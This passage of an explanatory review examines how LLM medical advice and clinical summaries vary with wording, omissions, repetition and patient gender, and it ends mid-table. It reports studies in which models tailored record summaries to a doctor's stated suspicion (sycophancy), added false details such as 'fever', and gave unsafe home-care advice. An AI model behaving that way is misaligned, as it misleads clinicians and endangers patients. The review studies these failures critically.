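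These differences were small on average. The charts for gender and ethnicity use scales that run to about 0.1 in log-odds, and a shift of that size would raise a probability from 50% to only 52.5%. Kearney and colleagues also selected the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small shift most easily reverses the answer. Their results do not mean that half of all Black patients receive different advice.

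Some users may also have stated their age or ethnicity outright in the earlier conversations, many of which were about values or controversial subjects. The experiment therefore shows that users' chat history can influence later medical advice, but not how much of that influence comes from their choice of words rather than from what they said.

The evidence on dialect that Kearney and colleagues review comes from outside medicine. They cite studies in which models performed worse on reasoning tasks written in African American English. They also cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets used this dialect. Another study found that the dialect had no significant effect on which universities or places to live models recommended.

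Gourabathina and colleagues intended their typing errors and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English, among others, but these errors are a poor imitation of second-language writing. Second-language writers may choose the wrong tense or a word that means something else, and "I have chest pain" is medically very different from "I had chest pain". Random letters and spaces rarely cause this kind of misunderstanding, so the results may not apply to these patients.

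### Typing errors and missing words

In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi (2026) reports better results for messy text. The team tested a GPT model, Llama and BlueBERT, an older medical language model. All three had to classify the emotion in tweets and the type of disease in research abstracts, and the GPT model and Llama also had to answer questions about hospital notes. The team added typing errors, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, such as "decease" for "disease", or deleted words, which they call redaction.

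In 151 of 270 comparisons (56%), performance improved or fell by less than 5%. The 270 comparisons are not independent, because the team scored each condition with three or four overlapping measures, such as accuracy and precision. Counting each condition once leaves 72, and the proportion is still 56%:

| Change | Conditions with stable or better performance | Conditions in which performance fell by more than half |
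|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 15 of 24 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 17 of 24 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 8 of 24 | 4 |

Deleting words did the most harm, probably because a reader can often work out a misspelled word, while deleting a word may remove a fact. The heaviest deletions removed half of the words, far more than most patients would leave out by accident.

Some of the improvements are less impressive than they sound. One abstract was about gallbladder cancer, and the expected answer was "digestive system disease". The model answered "neoplasm" (a tumour), which is medically reasonable but counted as a mistake. When the researchers garbled words such as "cancer", the model lost the most important fact in the text and therefore gave the expected answer, which raised its score.

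Joshi's results do not necessarily contradict the MIT experiment. They are averages over 1,000 test examples, and individual answers can change while the average stays about the same. None of Joshi's tasks involved advising a patient, so the study gives little reason to think that such advice would be stable.

### What patients leave out

Patients may omit important facts because they don't know which ones matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people use a chatbot when they have to decide what to tell it. The 1,298 participants, recruited in Britain, each read a description of an invented patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever source they normally would at home, which was mostly Google. Participants then had to identify the likely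 condition and choose what to do, such as treating it at home or calling an ambulance.

The models identified the condition 94% of the time when researchers gave them the full description directly, according to *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a New York Times report reprinted by CNA Lifestyle. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. The Decoder reports that the control group, which did not use the chatbots, did so in 47%. KIOS reports that only 43% of participants chose the right next step, and chatbot users did no better at this than the control group.

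Missing information explains part of the gap. One participant told a chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but left out details such as where the pain was. The chatbot suggested indigestion, when the correct answer was gallstones. CNA Lifestyle reports that users' omissions seemed to cause about half of the mistakes. The researchers read 30 conversations by hand, according to Nature Asia (2026), so the estimate is rough if it comes from those.

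Other failures had nothing to do with what users typed, so better-written messages would not have solved the whole problem. The chatbots sometimes gave false information, including an emergency number with too few digits. They suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions, but participants adopted only 1.33 of them, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Even with the full description, the models had trouble determining how urgently the patient needed care.

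### Two descriptions of one headache

The University of Oxford (2026), where the study's lead author works, lists as one of the main problems that slightly different questions got very different answers. In the best-known example, the pair of headache messages mentioned earlier, the invented patient had a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain), and both participants told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light.

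Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes two participants' descriptions of a headache. When one described having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", GPT-4o advised immediate medical attention. The other described a "terrible headache", and it suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark, quiet room.

These messages differ in meaning as well as wording. The first describes a headache that is more severe and began suddenly. The sudden onset is especially important because a severe headache that peaks within about a minute is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o was right to treat the first message as more alarming, and the pair illustrates missing information at least as much as sensitivity to wording.

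The second answer was still unsafe. A terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis as well as a bleed, and both are emergencies. The participant's omission helps explain why the answers differed, but GPT-4o had enough information to avoid recommending rest at home.

Chance may also have contributed, because the example compares only two conversations. Sending GPT-4o the second message many times, with and without the word "suddenly", would isolate the effect of that detail.

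### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded that it had phased out the tested model, GPT-4o, and that ChatGPT's current models answer health questions significantly better. Its spokesperson said internal data showed fewer errors in potentially urgent situations and that current models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. GPT-4o is old by the field's standards, so the 34.5% and 43% should not be taken as estimates for today's chatbots.

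The reply is less reassuring about the underlying problem. A more knowledgeable model cannot use a symptom that nobody mentions, and the tested models already identified 94% of conditions when given the full description. Asking more follow-up questions is the more relevant improvement, but a sixfold increase is hard to judge without the starting rate. If the older model asked a question in 5% of health conversations, the newer one would ask one in 30%, and most patients would still have to guess what to include.

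The experiment may also have made omissions more common than they are in real life. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, told the New York Times that people may write differently about their own health than about an invented case. Someone who actually has the worst headache of their life may be more likely to mention it than someone who has only read about it. But a real patient would also be writing while in pain and perhaps confused.

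## When treatment advice changes and when only its wording does

Most of the studies described so far compared answers that are easy to match, such as a multiple-choice letter, a yes or no, or a level of urgency. A doctor who asks about treatment usually gets several paragraphs, and two such answers are rarely worded identically even when they recommend the same treatment.

Advice can differ in treatment, dose, urgency ("today" or "at her next appointment"), conditions ("once the ulcer has healed") or strength (from "start" through "consider" to "may be reasonable"). Any of these differences can change what a patient receives, whereas a new word order or a synonym should not.

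### Four versions of advice on an anticoagulant

Suppose a doctor asks a model about a 70-year-old woman with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. She has high blood pressure and diabetes, weighs 75 kg and has healthy kidneys. An anticoagulant, which makes blood less likely to clot, would lower her risk of stroke but raise her risk of bleeding. Here are four answers the model might give. The third column shows word overlap, calculated as in the earlier chest-pain example.

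| Version | Advice | Word overlap with version 1 | Would a clinician act on it as on version 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start apixaban 5 mg twice a day. | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | Prescribe one 5 mg tablet of apixaban every morning and evening. | 0.20 | Yes |
| 3 | Start apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day. | 0.75 | No, because the dose is half as large |
| 4 | Apixaban 5 mg twice a day may be reasonable. | 0.60 | Not reliably, because some would prescribe it and others would wait |

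Doctors give the lower dose in version 3 to patients who meet at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a raised creatinine level, which suggests weak kidneys. This woman meets none of them, so the lower dose could leave her with too little protection against a stroke.

Exact matching counts versions 2, 3 and 4 as changes from version 1, although version 2 gives the same advice. With answers several paragraphs long, it would count nearly every pair as different. A similarity score can miss real changes in the advice. With a cut-off of 0.5, word overlap counts the wrong dose and the weaker recommendation as unchanged, and only version 2 as changed. Embeddings would probably match version 2 to version 1, but they would also tend to place versions 3 and 4 very close to version 1, for the reasons given earlier.

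A better method is to extract the treatment, dose, urgency, conditions and strength from each answer and compare them one by one. The result depends on how fine the categories are, as *The imitation game* (Li, Kalisa and colleagues, 2025) shows. It used an earlier trial in which 21 specialist centres in Germany and Austria each recommended treatment for the same five patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer. For the first patient, the most common plan came from three centres (14%), but from ten (48%) when the researchers ignored whether chemotherapy and radiotherapy came before or after surgery and left out heat treatment.

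The centres agreed more about which treatments to use than about their order, and neither figure is the true level of agreement. The order matters too, because radiotherapy before surgery causes more wound problems, while radiotherapy afterwards tends to cause more lasting stiffness.

### How much depends on "consider"

Clinical guidelines use specific words to show how strong a recommendation is. The *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action* guideline uses GRADE, a common system for rating evidence and recommendations. "Recommends" marks a strong recommendation, which most patients should follow, and "suggests" marks a conditional one, where different choices suit different patients. *Flying blind?* compared German guidelines, whose three grades are "should", "ought to" and "may be considered", with those of the English institute NICE, which uses "must", "should"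 and "consider". One German recommendation was worded so ambiguously that the researchers could not grade it.

Language models learn from guidelines like these, but also from a lot of other text that uses the same words loosely. So a reader can't tell whether "consider" in a model's answer reflects a formal grade or is just ordinary wording.

The difference could affect many patients. In *Evidence-informed language*, Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) asked 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat. On average, they would treat 88 after a strong recommendation and 46 after a weak one. Responses to the weak recommendation also varied more, with a standard deviation of 25 patients, compared with 14 for the strong one. So two doctors who read version 4 may treat the same woman differently. The survey measured intentions rather than prescriptions,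 and participants saw the strong and weak recommendations one after the other, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

### Four hospital decisions, asked five times

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, tested language models on decisions where guidelines leave room for judgement. They wrote four short hospital cases, each ending in a yes-or-no question, and gave each case to six models five times, always in a new conversation. Five models were general-purpose (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the sixth, OpenEvidence, is a medical tool trained on biomedical literature. The prompt for each case was always the same, so the results show how answers varied between runs and between models, but not how rewording affects them.

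| Decision | Each model's most frequent answer | Models with the same answer in all five runs | Models that split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuse a man with heart failure whose haemoglobin is 6.9 g/dL, just below the usual threshold of 7 | 4 transfuse, 2 observe | 2 | 2 |
| Restart apixaban before a woman goes home after treatment for a bleeding ulcer | 3 restart, 3 wait | 2 | 2 |
| Discharge a man recovering from pneumonia despite a small rise in creatinine | 3 discharge, 3 keep in hospital | 4 | 0 |
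| Give a substitute anticoagulant ("bridging") while a woman stops apixaban for a procedure | 1 bridge, 5 do not | 4 | 2 |

The paper measures internal consistency as the share of the five runs that gave the model's most frequent answer, and reports values as low as 0.60. That is the lowest possible value with two options and five runs, and tossing a coin would give 0.69 on average. The average across all 24 combinations of model and case was 0.85. Two runs of the same model on the same case gave opposite recommendations 25% of the time.

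Some of the apparent disagreement between models may also be due to chance. In the ulcer case, the models split three to three between waiting and restarting, but o1 and Grok each advised waiting in only three runs out of five. If one run of each had gone the other way, the split would have been five to one in favour of restarting. Five identical answers are also weak evidence of stability, since a model that gives an answer 90% of the time will give it in all five runs in 59% of five-run tests.

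The yes-or-no coding records reversals of a decision, but not smaller changes in strength or timing that could still affect care. Landon and colleagues treated "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation. Models that favoured transfusion tended to use firm wording ("transfusion is indicated"), while those against it were more tentative ("I might hold off"). Models that advised waiting to restart apixaban suggested anything from 4 to 14 days.

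OpenEvidence was the only model that never changed its answer, but also the only one that did not mention the woman's risk of stroke in the ulcer case. Gemini advised against discharging the pneumonia patient in all five runs, but it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. In both cases, a doctor who asked again would have got the same flawed reasoning.

Rates in other studies differ widely. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* tested newer models several times on 107 cases of liver, pancreatic and bile duct cancer. Repeat answers differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2 and 30.2% for GPT-4o. Although Gemini was more consistent than GPT-4o, its advice matched that of the hospital's specialist team less often, in 67% of cases compared with 73%.

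*Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* found that each model's advice on unburst brain aneurysms was almost perfectly repeatable, but that the models disagreed with one another in eight cases. In seven of those, Claude alone gave the more conservative advice. A patient could ask one model repeatedly and never learn that another would have recommended something else.

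### Diagnosis and management in synthetic emergencies

*Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) compares a neutral prompt with 20 variants that alter features such as politeness, punctuation, tone, urgency, length and intended audience. Harada ran three open models with 12 to 21 billion parameters on a local workstation. The benchmark presents six synthetic cases, such as pneumonia that develops into sepsis, in three stages each. The models had to answer in a fixed format, with probabilities for ten diagnoses and eight actions, such as giving antibiotics or moving the patient to intensive care.

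Harada measured how far two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, lay apart with the Jensen-Shannon distance:

$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}},\qquad M_i=\tfrac12(P_i+Q_i)$$

Identical sets have a distance of 0. If there were only two options and the probability of one fell from 70% to 30%, the distance would be about 0.3.

Management shifted more than diagnosis in all nine combinations of model and general instructions. The average distance was 0.16–0.36 for actions and 0.10–0.26 for diagnoses. By the last stage, the top-ranked action differed from the one under the neutral prompt in 25–58% of comparisons. Harada suggests that management depends more on thresholds, so a model's advice about the next step can change while its diagnosis stays the same.

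These figures don't directly measure differences in care. A patient with sepsis may need several of the eight actions together, such as antibiotics, fluids and oxygen, so a change in the top action could mean only that two necessary treatments swapped places. Some variants also changed the request rather than just its wording. Stressing the danger of missing a severe illness amounts to requesting more cautious advice, so a model that gives such advice is following the prompt. Harada ran every prompt three times but doesn't report how often the neutral prompt's results differed between runs, so it is unknown how much of the variation is due to chance. Harada also did not assess whether any of the advice was medically correct.

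Besides the probabilities, each model had to name its top action. Gemma 3 always kept to the format, but at the last stage the action it named was the one it had given the highest probability in only 39–40% of replies. Hospital software that displays the named action would therefore often show different advice from software that displays the most probable one, even when both use the same reply. The other two models rarely had this mismatch, but at the last stage DeepSeek-R1 produced unusable replies in 16–20% of cases and gpt-oss in 27–40%.

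Harada excluded invalid replies from the distance calculations. When gpt-oss was given instructions meant to make its output more stable, only 489 of 1,080 possible comparisons were usable, so its results may leave out many of its least stable answers.

### Whether doctors are steadier

Doctors disagree about such cases too, so the variation may reflect real medical uncertainty. Landon and colleagues partly accept this objection. In their summary for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, they write that disagreement between models was not entirely surprising, because six clinicians would probably disagree as well. They were more surprised that the same model gave conflicting answers.

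There is good evidence that doctors disagree about treatment. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* (Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 86 French specialists decided whether each of 41 stroke patients should have a clot removed through a catheter. In more than a third of the cases, at least a third of the specialists disagreed with the rest.

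Li and colleagues compared doctors and models on the same five sarcoma cases, putting each case to four models 21 times to match the 21 centres. The table shows the share of centres, or of a model's runs, that chose the most common plan.

| Patient | 21 centres | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 100% | 100% | 48% | 38% |
| 2 | 62% | 100% | 62% | 29% | 43% |
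| 3 | 33% | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| 4 | 52% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 48% |

The models' answers varied less than the centres' in 17 of the 20 comparisons. Claude and Llama ran at temperature zero, which explains much of their consistency, although DeepSeek's answers varied at the same setting.

But the 21 centres had teams with different experience, while the 21 runs came from one system, so a fairer comparison for a model is a single doctor who judges the same case more than once. *A computed tomography based survey study* tested surgeons this way on whether to operate on pelvic fractures. It reports their agreement with their own earlier decisions as kappa, which allows for chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The average was 0.58 for experienced surgeons and 0.51 for inexperienced ones. If they chose surgery about half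 the time, they reversed themselves in roughly 21% and 24% of cases, respectively. The models tested by Landon and colleagues did so in 25%. The decisions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to assume that individual doctors are much more consistent than the models on hard cases.

Doctors may still be less affected by irrelevant wording. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the MIT team that altered patients' messages, tested this by changing the patient's gender or the tone of the text. In cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the change, their accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and DeepSeek-R1's by 14.2. This comparison favours the physicians because it excludes cases where their majority advice changed, but it does show that the models changed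 their advice in cases where the physicians' majority advice did not change. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so the study can't show how often an individual doctor would have changed their advice.

If a model's variation reflected medical uncertainty, its answers should vary most where doctors disagree most. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. Twenty-five US physicians each chose between two acceptable options, and 12 models answered every case ten times. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The average correlation between a model's variation and the physicians' disagreement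 was practically zero (−0.005).

Most models' answers hardly varied, which left little to correlate, so this is weaker evidence against the objection than it first appears. It does show that a model can answer consistently even when doctors disagree. Rewording had a small effect in the same study, with paraphrases reversing fewer than 9% of three leading models' decisions, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original text.

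When the uncertainty is real, it is more useful for a model to state it than to change its answer between attempts. In the ulcer case, it could say that restarting apixaban at discharge and waiting up to a week are both defensible, that an earlier restart gives more protection against a stroke, and that a later one gives the ulcer more time to heal. It could give this answer every time, and the doctor would see where judgement is needed. If the model instead firmly recommends one option and then the other on the next attempt, the doctor will probably miss the uncertainty, because few people ask twice. Landon and colleagues found that no model explicitly mentioned the uncertainty in their cases. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one option, although the explanations usually mentioned considerations on both sides.

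A stated range of options is useful only if the options are acceptable. For the first sarcoma patient, Claude recommended radiotherapy followed by surgery in all 21 runs, a plan that none of the 21 centres had chosen. For the fifth patient, DeepSeek-R1 gave amputation as the best alternative in 18 of 21 runs, although under German guidelines doctors should first explore every way of saving the limb. A range is also not appropriate for every question. The 70-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation has a clear reason to take an anticoagulant, so an answer that presented treatment and no treatment as equally good would be wrong, even if the model gave it consistently.

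## Why one patient record yields different summaries

In January 2024, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan published a commentary in the medical journal JAMA on using LLMs to summarise patients' records. They had asked ChatGPT-4 to summarise a small sample of discharge documents, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* reports that repeating the same prompt on the same document produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the patient's history.

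Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) gives two reasons why one patient record yields different summaries. A model's output varies from run to run, and there is no correct answer to which facts a summary should include or in what order. Even a careful doctor has to make these choices, and also decide the summary's length, audience and tone. According to the University of Maryland School of Medicine, where Goodman and Morgan work, the commentary says there are no comprehensive standards for these summaries beyond a general view that they should be accurate and concise.

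### Two accurate summaries of one record

Accuracy and brevity leave a lot of room for difference. Suppose a hospital record contains twelve facts about an 82-year-old woman:

- She came to hospital after a fall in her kitchen.
- She had fallen twice before, four and five months earlier.
- X-rays showed no fracture.
- When she stood up, her systolic blood pressure dropped from 138 to 108 and she felt dizzy.
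- Her family doctor had started doxazosin, a blood-pressure drug, two weeks before the latest fall.
- The hospital stopped the doxazosin.
- The next day, she could stand without feeling dizzy.
- Before the fall, she walked unaided.
- She now needs a frame to walk.
- She lives alone.
- Her daughter visits every day.
- Her family doctor needs to check her blood pressure within a week.

Here are two summaries, each of which uses six of these facts.

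> **Reassuring:** An 82-year-old woman came in after a fall. X-rays showed no fracture. She had started doxazosin two weeks earlier. The hospital stopped the drug, and she can now stand without feeling dizzy. Her daughter visits every day.

A worrying summary of the record could read, "An 82-year-old woman who lives alone came in after her third fall in five months. Her blood pressure dropped when she stood up, and she felt dizzy. She used to walk unaided but now needs a frame."

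Neither summary contains a false statement. A doctor who read only the reassuring one might conclude that a drug had caused the fall and that the patient could go home. The worrying one suggests a frail woman who keeps falling, and might lead the same doctor to arrange a full assessment before she leaves. The reassuring summary omits that two of the falls happened before she started doxazosin, which is the best evidence against the drug as the explanation.

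Each summary contains no hallucinations and omits six facts, so counting errors would not distinguish the two. Both leave out the blood-pressure check, so a family doctor who received either one would not know to arrange it. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) lists follow-up care among the essential contents of a discharge summary, and both summaries are inadequate by that standard.

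There are 924 ways to choose six facts from twelve, and 720 ways to order each selection. Most would make poor summaries, but many would be defensible. Order matters because a busy reader may stop after the first sentence, and because placing two facts together can suggest that one caused the other. "She started doxazosin and fell two weeks later" may lead the reader to blame the drug, although nobody recorded it as the cause of the fall. Tone can also change the reader's impression. "She is walking with a frame" and "she can't walk without a frame" are both true of this patient, but the first sounds like progress and the second like decline.

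### Length and the intended reader

Developers make some of these decisions when they write the prompt. The prompt in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) specifies an approximate word count, with the active problems, assessment and plan before the supporting detail. It also instructs the model to fill the requested length with more detail rather than repeat the main points, but the model still has to select those details.

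*Possible or Definite?* (2026) uses different prompts for different readers. One is for a brief handover to the next clinician, covering the major problems, key findings and current status. The other is for a plain-language version for a patient or relative, in a "respectful, calm, and supportive" tone and with no change of meaning. These aims can conflict, because a calm account of three falls may sound less urgent than the clinician's version.

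Completeness and brevity also conflict. *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, a study at NYU Langone Health, judged summaries by whether they were complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented content. Adding the daughter's visits to the worrying summary would make it more complete but less concise, and these criteria don't establish which matters more. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared physician-written and model-written summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which were which. They rated the overall quality as similar, although the model's summaries were more concise and less comprehensive.

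### Summaries that fit the reader's suspicion

A doctor's request can also reveal what the doctor expects to find. Goodman and colleagues asked for summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions, mentioning a concern about either a heart attack or pneumonia. EHRIntelligence reports that the summaries differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on the concern mentioned. Their commentary treats this as a form of sycophancy. *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations* (McDonald, 2024) quotes its warning that such summaries could emphasise facts that fit "clinicians' preexisting suspicions" and so increase diagnostic errors.

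Some of this difference is desirable, because a doctor worried about a heart attack needs the patient's cardiac history near the top. But the model might leave out facts that point to another diagnosis. The demonstration shows that the stated concern can change a summary, but it was too small to show how often the change is harmful.

Goodman and colleagues also found a clear error in a summary of a chest X-ray report. The report gave chills and a dry cough as the reasons for the scan, but the model added "fever". Fever makes the symptoms fit pneumonia better, so a doctor might well accept the addition without checking.

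### Ten ordinary instructions for the same reports

An earlier study, *SPeC* (Chuang, Tang and colleagues, 2023), measured how much the instruction affects the summary. The researchers asked ChatGPT for good prompts for summarising clinical notes and used ten of its suggestions. They tested the prompts on 200 chest X-ray reports with three older models (Flan-T5, BART and Pegasus), which they had first trained on other reports of the same kind. The models turned the radiologist's detailed findings into a short conclusion, which the researchers compared with the radiologist's own.

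The comparison used ROUGE, a family of scores based on shared words. In its simplest form, ROUGE-1,

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the summary} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

The three models' average scores were between 0.53 and 0.57, with a standard deviation of only 0.007 to 0.013 across the ten prompts. Chuang and colleagues describe the variability as severe and propose a remedy for it. Their examples support that description, but their scores vary too little to support it.

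In one report, a line into a vein had been removed, but a Pleurx catheter, which drains fluid from around the lung, was still there. Flan-T5's summary correctly included trapped air on the right side of the chest with one prompt, but with another it wrongly included a possible pneumonia and the removal of the Pleurx catheter. The error about the catheter could mislead a doctor about whether the patient still had a drain.

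ROUGE gives the correct and wrong summaries similar scores. Each shares four words with the radiologist's 12-word conclusion. The correct summary has nine words and scores 8/21, or 0.38, while the wrong one has 11 words and scores 8/23, or 0.35. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* provides newer evidence of this weakness by comparing distorted summaries with neutrally reworded versions. In its results for Gemma 4, the two kinds of summary differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on a related ROUGE score and by at most 0.12 points on five-point ratings of accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

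The ten prompts in SPeC differed in content as well as wording. One asked the model to summarise the notes, another asked for medications and allergies, and a third asked for a prognosis, which the findings of a chest X-ray don't normally include. Some of the variation between summaries therefore came from asking for different things.

A simpler instruction was not always worse. In another example, the radiologist concluded that the patient had mild, unchanged fluid in the lungs and no sign of pneumonia. Only the summary from the plainest of three prompts included both points. But it also mentioned "mild cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart), although the report described the heart's size as at the upper end of normal.

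### Prompt design and errors in consultation notes

More recent work used doctors' judgements instead of ROUGE. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations. They did this 18 times, usually changing the prompt or procedure, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked every note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Errors counted as major if they could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

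The doctors found that 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) contained hallucinations and that the notes omitted information from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% against 17%), but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

These averages hide large differences between prompts. The table shows how many relevant transcript sentences were missing from the notes in five of the experiments. The rate in the last column is the total divided by the 2,755 sentences in the 25 transcripts.

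| Instructions to the model | Major omissions | Minor omissions | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a note from a template | 24 | 114 | 5.0% |
| List the facts first, then write the note | 47 | 188 | 8.5% |
| Use a revised template with detailed style rules | 10 | 74 | 3.0% |
| Fill in set fields for a record system | 61 | 130 | 6.9% |
| Fill in set fields, with style rules and fixed headings | 0 | 54 | 2.0% |

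Hallucinations varied even more. There were 54 when the model listed the facts first, but three with the final version of the set fields. Listing the facts first was meant to help the model organise clinical details precisely, but that experiment alone produced more than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study. A sensible-sounding change to a prompt can therefore make notes much less safe.

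Some improvements are more certain than others. Asgari and colleagues report that the revised template reduced major hallucinations by 75%, but the number fell only from four to one. If both templates were equally prone to such errors, five errors would split 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, more than a third of the time. Major omissions fell from 61 to zero, a drop far too large to attribute to chance.

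Asgari and colleagues refined the prompts on the same 25 consultations they used to score them, so the best versions may do worse on new patients. They tested only one model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Some of them are employees of Tortus AI, which develops this kind of software. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates. The rate from Asgari and colleagues is at the bottom of that range and should not be taken as typical.

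### Rewording only the instruction

Asgari and colleagues redesigned their prompts by adding rules such as "always list each drug's dose" or "include important negative findings". A model that follows such rules ought to write a different note. The results don't show what would happen if a hospital only reworded its prompt, for example from "Summarise this record for the next doctor" to "Write the next doctor a summary of this record".

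Few studies, even from 2026, test what happens when the summarising instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) comes fairly close, but its alternative instructions are for rewriting clinical notes rather than summarising them, and they specify different results, such as minimal changes, strictly formal language or simpler English.

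*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) examines the prompt as one of several factors and shows that its effect depends on the model. On the hallucination measure, the odds ratio for a change of prompt was 1.52 for Qwen 3 4B and 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Because the same change had opposite effects on the two models, a prompt that works well with one model may not suit the model that replaces it.

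A proper paraphrase test would also need a baseline for run-to-run variation. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) measures this variation in non-medical text by generating several summaries of each document with a fixed prompt and calculating the cosine similarity of every pair. As with treatment advice, this score can miss differences in content. The reassuring and worrying summaries could get a high score even though they share only one of the twelve facts.

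### The same care record for a man and a woman

Summaries can also change when the prompt stays the same and only a detail of the record differs. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested this with the records of 617 older people who received care from a London local authority. Llama 3 produced a second version of each record with the person's gender swapped. Software then checked that both versions had the same number of sentences and, apart from gendered words, the same word counts. Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because gender would matter in those cases.

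Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B were released in 2024, and BART and T5 in 2019. The table shows how often the two newer models used words related to three themes in their summaries.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
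| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant difference in any theme or single word. The two older models fell in between, with some differences in the words they used for men and women.

Gemma also used different words for men and women. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. "Despite" was more common for women (753 times against 478), often to say that a woman was managing well despite her impairments. One summary said that an 84-year-old man who lived alone had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The summary of the same record for a woman described her as independent "despite her limitations" and able to maintain her personal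 care.

Most of these differences came from omissions. In almost 1.6 million checks for 54 medical terms, Rickman found only 18 cases where a summary included a term that was absent from the original record. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". That phrase is accurate, but it gives a care manager much less reason to treat her case as urgent.

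The paired examples are more striking than the averages, but any one of them could be due to chance because the models sampled their output, so the totals are better evidence. Rickman found the same contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 in about 400 synthetic records. However, the Gemma results apply to the model's first generation, and Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* reports Google's reply that Gemma was already in its third. Llama 3's results show that such differences are not inevitable, even in a small model.

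### How the format affects a later prediction

Whether these differences matter depends partly on what the summary is for. *DistillNote* (Boll, Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested how well three summary formats preserved the information needed to identify heart failure. The study used 64,734 hospital admission notes and three models: DeepSeek-R1 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and Phi-4 14B. Each model wrote a summary in one step, a structured summary with four sections, and a "distilled" summary that condensed the structured one.

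The researchers then trained the models to predict heart failure from the full notes or from one type of summary. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with heart failure gets a higher risk score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Text | Average length | Average AUROC | Phi-4's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
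| Full note | 412 words | 0.939 | 0.941 |
| One-step summary | 262 words | 0.927 | 0.929 |
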